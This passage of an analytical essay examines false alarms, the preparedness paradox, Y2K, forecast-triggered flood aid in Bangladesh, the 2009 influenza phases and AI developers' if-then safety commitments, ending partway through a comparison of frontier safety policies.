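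Other warnings are not yet due. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave "around 2030" as his own estimate. Forecasters who keep changing their predicted dates invite suspicion, but they should revise their estimates when evidence arrives. Over a longer period, most revisions, like those of the Metaculus median, have brought the date closer.

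When a warning gives only a small probability, several quiet years are hardly evidence against it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while practised forecasters with strong records put it at 0.38 percent. Both estimates are low enough that each group expected several quiet years.

Some developments arrived earlier than forecasters expected, and a count of false alarms alone misses these errors. In 2021, professional forecasters working with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best AI model would solve about 13 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and about half of them by 2025. A model solved half of them in 2022. In the 2022 tournament, the practised forecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard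 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. These were forecasts of capabilities rather than harms, but warnings about AI-assisted hacking depended on the same kind of estimate, and attackers increasingly bore those warnings out between 2024 and 2026.

### Have AI warnings spent their credibility?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that they had predicted a rapid takeoff in which one company's model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models had stayed close together. This was a fair point about the evidence up to then, but he treated the question as settled more than two years before the scenario in *AI 2027* was due to end.

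Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that if AI developers' safety rules trigger a response too easily, the false positives "erode credibility and generate pressure to relax standards", but if they trigger one too rarely, harm builds up unnoticed. Mengesha adds that the risk of setting a trigger wrongly gives companies a reason to avoid precise triggers. Vague rules avoid clear false alarms but also fail to give anyone a clear signal to act.

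In reply to the general complaint about repeated warnings, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that if something dangerous will happen at an unknown point as a technology advances, anyone suitably careful will warn before that point and will probably be wrong several times. If people conclude from these false alarms that the danger is imaginary, they will be unprepared when it arrives.

Alexander is right that a few early alarms prove little, but people could use the same argument to excuse any number of failures. How much credibility a warner should lose depends on what they said. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that a warner is right and that there is no danger, and five new generations of AI then pass without a disaster. If the warner had put the risk at 10 percent per generation, our confidence in them should fall from 50 percent to 37 percent. If they had said 50 percent,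 it should fall to 3 percent. If they had said only that disaster was "possible", we could not calculate the drop, and people would probably judge the warner by their existing sympathies.

Warnings about AI come from companies, campaigners, academics and former employees, who often disagree with one another, and the public may blame all of them for one group's mistake. A careful forecaster can therefore lose credibility without having made a bad forecast, and a careless one takes only part of the blame for a false alarm. Official tornado warnings in the United States don't have this problem because a single agency issues them all.

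### How warners can protect their credibility

The simplest remedy is to state a probability. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes an experiment in which people received different kinds of advice on whether to take costly protective action. Probabilities were better at persuading them to act than flat recommendations, which gave a false impression of certainty and lost more credibility after false alarms. Flat recommendations worked better when the right choice was to do nothing. Advice that combined a probability with a recommendation had most of the benefits of both. A general explanation of how the adviser turned risks into recommendations was not a good substitute for stating the probability.

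If someone warns of ten unrelated events and correctly gives each a 5 percent chance, there is a 60 percent chance that none of them will happen. Outsiders therefore need many such forecasts to tell a good forecaster from an alarmist, and there will never be many forecasts of human extinction to check.

Dated claims help with this, especially claims about smaller events that should come first. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research by 2030 could say what share of a laboratory's experiments AI should be running by 2028, and what result would make them move the date. In early 2026, a self-assessment of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 found that measured progress had been about two thirds as fast as in the scenario. That figure is more useful than a general admission that progress is slower, because it shows readers how large the error was.

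Graded alerts let forecasters report weak evidence without reducing trust in their strongest warnings. Suppose forecasters split the hospital network's first forecast into two levels, with red alerts in the months when the cautious forecast would also give a warning and amber alerts for the first forecast's other warnings. The red alerts are right 77 percent of the time and the amber alerts 22 percent. If managers respond to each level as often as it is right, the forecast's realized value rises from 22 to 32 without any new information. The main danger is that managers will treat an amber alert as permission to do nothing, when it still justifies defence because 22 percent is above the action threshold.

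Published track records would let people judge each warner separately, if warners recorded their forecasts in advance and included the ones that failed. These records would be less useful for choosing between views of the distant future. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, it found no meaningful link between how accurate people had been and how worried they were about long-term catastrophe. A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is a reason to trust someone's next one-year forecast, but an official can't use it to decide whether 0.38 percent or 3 percent is the better estimate of the chance of extinction.

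## Why successful prevention can look like a false alarm

A forecasting track record can mislead when people act on the forecasts. If a warning leads to a defence that works, the harm does not happen, and the warning looks the same in the record as a false alarm. This effect is known as the preparedness paradox.

When a warning prompts people to defend themselves and the harm then doesn't occur, observers don't see the disaster that the defence prevented. They infer that the threat was never serious, and are then less willing to support the next defence. The swine flu warning of 1976, by contrast, was an actual false alarm, because the virus had stopped spreading before anyone was vaccinated.

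The paradox can make a good forecast look worthless. Suppose the hospital network's defence stops four in five attacks altogether instead of limiting the damage, and the action threshold is still 12.5 percent. Over 1,000 months the first forecast gives 170 warnings, and attacks would follow 80 of them if managers never defended. If they defend after every warning, attacks follow only 16. That is 9 percent of warnings, which is below the threshold, so a manager who trusted the record would stop defending. Attacks would then follow 47 percent of warnings again.

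The evidence that support for prevention falls after it succeeds is mostly anecdotal. In *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a physician interviewed about Israel's 2013 polio campaign said that after years of successful prevention "it is very hard to convince people to get vaccinated". *Perception of the threat of War in Israel* found that Israelis had come to see missiles less as a personal risk, possibly because missile defence reassured them. They may also have got used to the threat.

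### The Year 2000 computer problem

The most disputed case is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that banks, power grids and the chips in industrial equipment would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, but the evidence for them is poor.

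The Y2K date change brought hundreds of reported glitches but no serious disruption. By 6 January, some people were already claiming that the bug had never existed, as the New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday* noted (Rankin, 2000).

The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that the repairs averted serious failures. He ran the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K services, so he had a stake in that conclusion, but his examples are specific. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997, and the security system let nobody in or out. BP found one error on its oil platforms that it thought justified its entire Y2K programme.

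Some faults were missed. A system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Staff discovered the fault only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He had said so publicly before the date change, so he had a stake too. He would have repaired critical systems in advance and left the rest until something broke, an approach known as "fix on failure". His best evidence comes from those who did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe, and many small firms and schools in richer countries, ignored the problem almost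 entirely. A quasi-official British body advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country had serious trouble.

Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries did more than they seemed to. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but only a few cents later, because programmers had built automatic tools. Late starters could also skip equipment that others had already found safe. The Senate committee, which called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising", added that multinational companies had fixed their foreign sites and that many operators had extra staff on hand or switched to manual control.

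Quiggin answers that if waiting worked so well for Italy, Australia should have waited too. That is a good argument for one country but not for all of them, since somebody had to build the tools. Waiting was also riskier for the countries that depended most on computers.

Quiggin has a stronger case about embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of them would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Checking devices such as office microwaves for year-2000 faults was a waste of time.

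Quiggin and Thomas disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin's later essay, *Y2K*, accepts that systems which relied critically on correct dates needed fixing, and Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. The early repairs to critical systems probably prevented serious failures, while much of the later, broader effort probably achieved little. But a policy of fix on failure works only if people notice the failure, and the hospital system kept running while it gave wrong answers.

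Both also reject the conclusion that many people drew from the episode. Quiggin (2009) observed in *An echo of Y2K* that self-described climate sceptics had made Y2K a staple of their rhetoric since January 2000, and Thomas complains that people cite it as a reason to ignore experts. But the Senate committee thought Y2K had made executives take computer security more seriously, so the paradox does not always reduce support for future prevention.

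### How to tell good defence from a weak threat

The clearest test of whether prevention worked is a similar case in which nobody acted. Thomas quotes an example from the end of 1996, when a leap-year error shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the error in time and overrode the system by hand. Italy is a much weaker comparison because it made some repairs and benefited from other countries' work.

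Repaired faults are useful evidence if somebody worked out what they would have done if left unrepaired. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which about three had a fault. Kraft had reason to check them all, even though most checks found no fault, because it couldn't know in advance which three mattered and a faulty controller would have forced it to stop a production line. A count of faults doesn't show how serious each one was, because a stopped production line and a wrong date on a bus ticket each count as one.

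Near misses are harder to interpret. In surveys before the date change, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public noticed. This shows that the bug was common, but also that firms could usually fix it quickly.

A warning can be easier to judge afterwards if it was recorded in advance, along with the action it assumed. In 1998 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, warned that many critical federal systems would not be ready for the year 2000 "unless progress improves dramatically", in a passage collected by the Co-Intelligence Institute. Progress did improve, so the calm that followed does not refute the warning. From September 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center correctly predicted few if any serious disruptions. That November John Koskinen, who led the American effort, said, also correctly, that the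 main national networks were ready but that "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999).

The travel warnings were also forecasts of what would happen to countries that had not prepared, and they were wrong. Together, these forecasts suggest that officials judged the repaired systems well but overestimated the danger to the unrepaired ones.

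### Scoring a forecast that changes the outcome

The paradox also distorts formal scores. Suppose one forecaster gives the hospital network a 47 percent chance of attack in months with a warning and 2.4 percent in other months. A second forecaster says 10 percent every month. The table gives their expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | If nobody acts | If managers defend after every warning |
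|---|---|---|
| Gives warnings | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| Always says 10% | 0.090 | 0.039 |
| Gives warnings, with separate odds for defending and not defending | 0.062 | 0.034 |

The forecaster who gives warnings scores much better than the rival if nobody acts on them, but worse once managers do, even though the rival's forecasts helped nobody. A tournament that ranked people this way would reward those whose forecasts were too uninformative to act on.

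Hospitals have this problem with computer models that predict which patients will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent the low blood pressure, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. The models that prompt the best treatment may therefore look the least accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often doctors follow a model's advice. If the model's accuracy falls only where doctors follow its advice, effective treatment is the likely reason.

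Sometimes any probability that forecasters announce will be wrong, because the response to it changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from COVID-19. If forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak above 50 percent, the government imposes social distancing and no outbreak follows. If they put it at 50 percent or below, the government does nothing and the outbreak occurs.

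A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper's AI whose forecast of a bank run makes readers more or less likely to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate, because readers' reactions to each one would make the actual probability match it.

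A conditional forecast gives a separate probability of the outcome under each possible response. In the COVID-19 example, forecasters could predict a large outbreak without distancing and no large outbreak with it. Both predictions are correct, and publishing them does not change that. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures for several levels of emissions. The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the responses it lists. The forecast can still be wrong if it also frightens people into staying at home.

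Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because people see the result of only one response. Boeken and colleagues show how a forecaster could exploit this. Suppose an official will pick whichever of two measures seems more likely to work. The first really has a 50 percent chance of working and the second 25 percent. An honest forecaster leads the official to pick the first measure and expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who falsely gives the first measure a 20 percent chance, but is honest about the second, gets the official to pick the second. Its result is easier to predict, so the forecaster expects a score of about 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the first measure is never tried.

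One remedy is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the official's decision turns out. Another is to assign responses partly at random, so that every part of the forecast is sometimes tested. Balcarcel and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals give a model to some units and not others and compare patient outcomes. This comparison avoids the accuracy problem, but it takes years, and for a rare catastrophe there would be too few events to count.

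Forecasters can also avoid the problem by predicting only events so close that no one has time to respond, but such forecasts are of little use as warnings.

### What a quiet year says about AI safeguards

Suppose an AI developer adds a filter to its model that blocks help with cyberattacks, and a year passes without a serious attack that used the model. The threat may be strong, with a 50 percent chance of such an attack each year without the filter and 5 percent with it, or weak, with a 5 percent chance either way. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should still think so, because a quiet year was 95 percent likely in both cases. Without the filter, the same quiet year should have lowered their confidence in the strong threat from 50 to 34 percent.

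The developer can test the model with the filter off, much as Chrysler set its clocks forward. But unlike a date bug, an attack requires someone to carry it out, so the test can show that the model would be useful to a criminal but not that any criminal would use it. To show that, the developer needs evidence of attempts, such as blocked requests from accounts with links to known attackers. A raw count of blocked requests would include many from students and security researchers.

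Software flaws offer a better comparison because some owners always install patches late. If attackers break into unpatched machines but not patched ones, the flaw was dangerous and the patch worked. This comparison can still exaggerate the danger, since attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw, and they may concentrate on unpatched machines because the rest are protected.

Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to judge later by giving the chance of harm both with and without a named safeguard, as some have done for biological risks from AI. Someone must then record whether and when the developer adopted the safeguard, so that evaluators know which probability to check.

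### When the paradox becomes an excuse

People can use the same reasoning to defend almost any failed prediction, because if a disaster doesn't come, the person who predicted it can credit whatever precautions were taken. Quiggin points out that this made it safe for officials to recommend the most thorough Y2K repairs, since they could attribute the calm to their own work. Shortly after the date change, Koskinen said that the world as we knew it would have ended if everyone had stopped work on the problem two years earlier. He had apparently said much the same before, but because the country kept working on the problem, nothing that happened there could have proved him wrong.

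A written forecast is a better record of what people expected than their memory is. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) wrote that it could not predict what would happen because "the data simply does not exist". A year later it called the good results in the United States "not unexpected". The committee had learned a lot in between, but readers can't tell from the later remark how confident it was on 31 December 1999.

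Anyone who credits prevention when a predicted harm doesn't occur should be able to name the defence and show that it was in place in time. They should also check what happened in places that lacked it. This explanation fails the test for both the GPT-2 warnings and the 2023 open letter, because a copy of GPT-2 was public before OpenAI's release delay ended and no leading developer paused after the letter.

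## Plans that fix the action before the warning comes

Officials usually argue about a warning after they receive it, when time is short and somebody has to pay at once. With a trigger-action plan, they have that argument beforehand and decide which signal will lead to which action, who will take it and how it will be funded.

A complete plan has six parts. The indicator is what people measure, such as the height of a river, and the threshold is the value at which they act. A named person or team decides whether the indicator has crossed the threshold. The remaining parts are the action, money set aside for it, and a rule for standing down if the threat fades. The American swine flu programme of 1976 had no such rule.

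Aid agencies have tested these plans more thoroughly than anyone else. They traditionally raise money after a disaster, and only about 12 percent of disaster funding over two decades went to reducing risk beforehand, according to *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015). The paper proposed a system in which a forecast automatically releases money for actions agreed in advance.

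### From a river forecast to cash in Bangladesh

In June 2020 the United Nations and its partners finished a plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), for severe floods on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. The table summarises the plan's two stages.

| Part | Readiness stage | Payment stage |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Forecast flow at the Bahadurabad gauge, 10 days ahead | Forecast water level at the same gauge, 5 days ahead |
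| Threshold | More than a 50% chance of over 100,000 cubic metres per second, across three days | 0.85 metres above the government's danger level |
| Who confirms it | A monitoring team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent | The same team |
| Action | Check lists of recipients and prepare supplies | Send cash, and hand out livestock feed, storage and hygiene kits |
| Money | Part of a $5.34 million reserve | The rest of the reserve |

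The second stage also worked as a partial stand-down rule. If the five-day forecast had stayed below its threshold, the agencies would have spent money only on preparations.

The UN's head of emergency relief approved the plan on 26 June. Eight days later the ten-day forecast crossed the first threshold. *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) records that the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund then released the money within four hours, faster than it ever had before. Staff of the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, began phoning households to check their details. On 11 July the five-day forecast crossed the second threshold. On 14 July the agency sent more than half of the payments, each worth about $53, to people's mobile phones. Forecasters expected the river to peak at the gauge on 17 July.

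On average, households received the money seven days before the water peaked in their area. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund arrived about 100 days after the peak.

The World Food Programme moved so quickly that it had time to sign up only one mobile payment company, bKash. The programme reached 38,000 households by phone but paid only 23,434, because it left out people whose bKash accounts were inactive, blocked or wrongly recorded. Nobody had planned for this, and it was probably the weakest part of the operation.

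### What the evaluations found

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, surveyed 6,803 households that the agency had selected for payment and, for comparison, 2,235 that it had excluded, all from the same lists of poor families. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, children had eaten three meals the previous day in 84 percent of the paid households and 80 percent of the others. Respondents in paid households also rated their lives at about 2.4 out of 10, compared with 2.0 in the excluded households.

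Some of the benefit came from what people did before the water peaked. Paid households were 11 percent more likely to evacuate family members and 23 percent more likely to evacuate livestock. In a later survey, 29 percent of unpaid households recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood, compared with about 11 percent of paid households. The payment may have helped partly as a warning, since only 60 percent of unpaid households remembered receiving any warning.

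The study was not randomised, and people with working accounts may have differed from their neighbours in ways the researchers could not measure. It also compared cash with no cash, so it does not show whether families would have gained as much from the same money a month later.

A randomised trial has since tested the timing of payments directly. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) covers 138 villages in Nepal during a 2022 flood and 300 in Bangladesh during a 2024 flood. Every household in the trial received a flood warning and a single payment, worth about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. Some villages got the money within days of the flood's peak and others a month or more later.

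Before the later payments went out, the early group scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of diet, and the share of households with an acceptable diet was 4.2 percentage points higher. The early group also reported less anxiety and depression, and in Bangladesh they had borrowed 17 percent less. Once the other villages had their money, the two groups looked much the same. Early payment therefore gave families several better weeks at the worst time of the year, and their diet was no worse afterwards.

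The trial has two limits that matter for forecasting. In Nepal, the river crossed the threshold on 8 October and peaked on 9 October, but the first payments arrived on 11 October, so the Nepalese half tested fast relief rather than action before a flood. The World Food Programme also chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, so the trial could not measure how much an agency gains in practice by waiting to see whom the flood has hit.

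In a trial in Mongolia, aid workers paid randomly chosen herders an average of $236 after forecasters predicted a medium to very high risk of extreme cold in the west of the country for the winter of 2020/21. The extreme conditions reached only a third of the region, according to RWI's *From forecasts to action*. Poorer herders who received the money ended up with more animals and ate better, but the researchers found no detectable effect across all herders.

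Larger payments may do more. In 2022, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, gave about $450 each to 1,450 households in Nigeria, as it describes in *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*. Half got the money when a flood forecast crossed its threshold, and half got it after the flood. Those paid early invested more in productive assets and relied less on harmful ways of coping, according to the organisation's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023).

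The benefits to households are modest in most of these studies, but the evidence that the plans speed up the response is much stronger. Anticipation Hub (2025) reports that the World Food Programme got cash to more than 83,500 people within 72 hours after a forecast crossed the flood threshold for Nigeria's Benue River on 8 September 2025.

### Somalia in 2011

The famine in Somalia shows what can happen when there is no money set aside to act on good warnings. It probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them children under five, according to Inter Press Service's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017).

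*When early warning is not enough* (FEWS NET, 2012) describes 11 months of warnings before the UN declared a famine in Somalia in July 2011. The warnings came from two organisations, one of which was FEWS NET, a famine warning network that the US government funds. In December 2010 regional analysts called for "preemptive action". On 15 March 2011 FEWS NET warned of "localised famine conditions" in the south if the spring rains failed badly.

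During several months of urgent warnings, donors provided only 47 percent of the money the UN had asked for. Within two months of the declaration, they had given more than the original request, but by then the situation had become so much worse that the UN nearly doubled its appeal. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues list several reasons for the delay, including long debates about what to do, donors' reluctance to pay for something that might not happen, and the lack of anyone responsible for acting on a warning.

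In effect, the donors' threshold for acting was the declaration of famine. But analysts declare a famine only when, among other things, at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day, so donors who wait for a declaration are responding to deaths rather than to a forecast. Rob Bailey of the think tank Chatham House argues in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012) that earlier help could have protected people's livelihoods and stopped the slide into starvation.

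A trigger-action plan would have solved only part of the problem. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, conclude that war was the main reason a food crisis became a famine. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned several aid agencies, and some agencies feared prosecution under American counterterrorism law if their aid reached the group. Money in March would have bought food and animal feed for the areas aid workers could reach, but it would not have given them access to the rest.

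### How to choose the threshold

The Bangladeshi planners based their threshold on the water level at which people leave home. Surveyors measured the height of yards, toilets, wells and floors in part of the flood plain, and residents told them that people leave when water covers the floor. That happens roughly once in ten years, when the river is about one metre above the government's danger level. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the planners set the threshold 15 centimetres lower, at 0.85 metres, to avoid missing a flood that the forecast slightly underestimated.

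The next step is to check that the action is worth its cost at that threshold. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues use the ordinary cost-loss comparison but add an extra cost for false alarms, such as returning supplies to a warehouse or repairing a damaged reputation. Write R for the share of warnings that a disaster follows, C for the cost of acting, V for the loss that acting avoids, and F for the extra cost of a false alarm. Their rule then simplifies to

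R > (C + F) / (V + F)

The hospital network's threshold rises from 12.5 percent to 22 percent if each false alarm costs a further 100. Planners who leave out this added cost, F, will set the threshold too low, and may find after two or three false alarms that nobody wants to follow the plan.

Lead time also limits the choice of action. There isn't enough time to build a drainage canal between a forecast and a storm, but volunteers can clear an existing one if they have a few weeks. Forecasts are usually less accurate further ahead, so planners may have to choose between acting on a poor forecast and waiting until only weaker measures are possible. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* examines this dilemma.

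Splitting the plan into stages eases this problem, because people can take cheap steps on weak evidence and save the expensive ones for later. Hassan checked the two Bangladeshi thresholds against records going back to 1987. The river forecast would have crossed the readiness threshold five times, but the water reached the payment threshold in only two of those cases. That 60 percent false alarm ratio is tolerable when the response is a round of phone calls. The misses were more worrying. The water reached the payment threshold three other times without any readiness signal, so the planners allowed the fund to release money on the five-day forecast alone.

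The people who have to act may tolerate fewer false alarms than the formula allows. A British pilot scheme sent emergency responders alerts of extreme rainfall, and in the areas studied, flooding followed 9 of 36 early advisories. Responders said that if fewer than 70 percent of alerts were right, they could do little more than raise awareness. Although 86 percent found the alerts useful, only 59 percent acted on them, and many were still working out their own plans. Planners need to learn about this reluctance before they set a threshold, while they can still look for an action modest enough to suit the evidence.

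Finally, the reserve has to cover false alarms. If half of all activations are unnecessary, a fund needs enough money for two activations per flood, because a single false alarm could otherwise empty it before the flood comes.

### Thresholds that are too high and indicators that miss the threat

The people who set a threshold sometimes have a financial reason to set it high. In 2017 the World Bank launched a pandemic insurance scheme, financed partly by selling bonds. Investors earned generous interest but lost their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For Ebola, these included at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but barely crossed the border, so the insurance paid nothing, although a separate cash fund in the scheme did contribute. The insurance did not pay out for COVID-19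 until April 2020, partly because the conditions included a 12-week wait.

An indicator can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The Jamuna plan depended on the water level at one gauge. Hassan notes that the harm from a flood depends on how long it lasts as well as how deep it is, and in 2020 much of the water stayed for more than six weeks. A lower but longer flood could do as much damage without reaching the threshold. The flood also peaked more than two weeks later in some villages than in others, so some families had far more time to prepare.

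One way to reduce false alarms is to require more than one kind of evidence. In Nepal, agencies could pay households only after an alert from the national weather and river service, together with either a high forecast or a high river level. But each extra requirement can also cause agencies to miss a flood or lose a day.

### The 2009 influenza phases

The 2009 influenza pandemic combined several of these problems. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale and defined phase 6 as sustained community spread in more than one region of the world, regardless of the disease's severity. Several European governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared phase 6.

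A new influenza virus appeared in April 2009 and spread quickly, but most people who caught it recovered without treatment. In May several governments, including those of Britain and Japan, urged the WHO to consider severity before it moved to phase 6. They had accepted the definition of phase 6 when the threat was hypothetical and wanted to change it once it was about to have consequences. Their objection was reasonable, since severity mattered and the definition left it out. The WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June.

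Demand for the vaccine was low, and governments had far more than they could use. Britain's contract with Baxter had a break clause, but its contract with GlaxoSmithKline did not, so ministers had to negotiate their way out. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. Some critics also suspected that advisers with ties to vaccine companies had influenced the declaration.

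Harvey Fineberg, who had helped to review the 1976 swine flu programme, led an outside review of the WHO's conduct. In 2011 his committee reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the phases as needlessly complex and the WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity.

The advance contracts were a reasonable idea. Manufacturers need months to produce a vaccine, and countries without contracts had to wait behind those that had them. The warning was not a false alarm either, since researchers later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. The mistake was to let an indicator of spread alone trigger a very large purchase, in some cases with no way to stop it. Governments could have reserved factory capacity at phase 6 and bought most of the doses only after early data on severity, much as the Bangladeshi planners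 separated phone calls from payments.

### What commitment buys and what it gives up

*How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?* points out in its lessons from Bangladesh that a trigger makes action the default. Without a plan, officials must justify the expense if they act but seldom have to explain doing nothing. Once a plan is in place, they have to give reasons for holding back.

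Agreeing on the plan early also helps. When the UN approved the Jamuna plan on 26 June, nobody knew whether a severe flood would come that year, so people could discuss what the money should buy and how many false alarms they would accept without having to decide on a particular payment. The plan also settled who would act, which removes the temptation for each agency to wait for another. It offers some protection from blame too, because an official who followed an agreed procedure that everyone expected to produce some false alarms is easier to defend than one who took the risk alone.

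People who follow such a plan do, however, give up some chances to use their judgement. The hospital network's first forecast is worth 47 a month if managers respond to every warning. If managers with discretion could recognise and ignore half of the false alarms, the value would rise to 51.5. They would still do worse than an automatic rule unless they acted on at least 91 percent of the remaining warnings, and few organisations in this history have come close to that.

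Discretion can do better when the action is expensive. If defence costs 500, an automatic response to the same forecast loses 21 a month, while managers who could screen out half of the false alarms would at least break even. Discretion is therefore most useful for expensive measures that are hard to reverse, and least useful for cheap ones that people tend to put off.

People can also start deciding case by case again without intending to. Under the Jamuna plan, the UN's senior official in Bangladesh could call a coordination meeting as soon as a forecast crossed a threshold. The payments went ahead in 2020, but a less determined organisation could easily end up reconsidering whether to act at such a meeting. A sensible safeguard is to allow threshold changes only between flood seasons and to require anyone who overrides the plan to record why.

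Committing to a plan in advance also ties people to the threat they had in mind when they wrote it. Britain's influenza plan was of limited use against a coronavirus. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues warn that procedures written for one place are unlikely to work in another, so each river needs its own study.

### Which threats suit such a plan

River floods suit a trigger-action plan unusually well. Water rises upstream before it reaches the villages below, publishing the threshold does not affect the flood, and the planners in Bangladesh had 55 years of records from which to estimate how often the river reaches a given level.

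Unlike a flood, a human attacker who knows which signal will prompt a response can stay just below it or attack in a different way. The NYU Center on International Cooperation also wants clear thresholds for action in conflict prevention, but governments and armed groups can hide or dispute the evidence. Plans against human opponents need indicators that are hard to manipulate, and probably more than one.

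These plans also need enough time between the signal and the harm, and an action that people know how to carry out in that time. In Nepal there was only one day between the two, and the money came late. In Somalia there were months, but aid workers could not safely reach many of the people who needed help.

The action should do little damage if the threat never arrives. Cash is a good choice because poor families can use it even if no flood comes. Closing an airport or vaccinating a whole country would do more damage after a false alarm, so a plan for such a measure needs stronger evidence and a firm rule for stopping.

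New threats, including many from AI, lack the long record that planners need to estimate how often false alarms will occur. Organisations can still commit in advance to cheap early steps, such as checking equipment or putting staff on call. For expensive steps, they can agree in advance who must decide, how soon after the signal, and which budget the money will come from, but leave the decision itself open until they have seen the evidence.

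## If-then commitments by AI developers

AI developers' version of the trigger-action plan is the if-then commitment, a promise to apply a stated safeguard if a stated capability or risk appears. Developers publish these commitments in frontier safety policies, which cover severe risks from their most advanced models. These policies usually start from a test of what a model can already do, whereas a flood plan starts from a river forecast. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares the tests to tripwires, because a developer can promise to respond to a dangerous capability without predicting when it will appear.

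Such a policy could remove several causes of inaction, since the people who receive the warning can act on it and have already agreed on what to do. But the developer also writes the rule, runs the test, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and loses sales if it has. The aid agencies in Bangladesh had no comparable reason to hope that their trigger would not be met.

### From a test to a safeguard

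The developer first describes a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Staff and outside experts then test each new model for signs of it. If the results don't rule the capability out, the developer adds safeguards before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous capabilities, before developing it further. Executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

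The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Trigger | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels", with alerts set to go off earlier |
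| What follows | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | A review of the written case for safety before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a safety group | An internal governance body |

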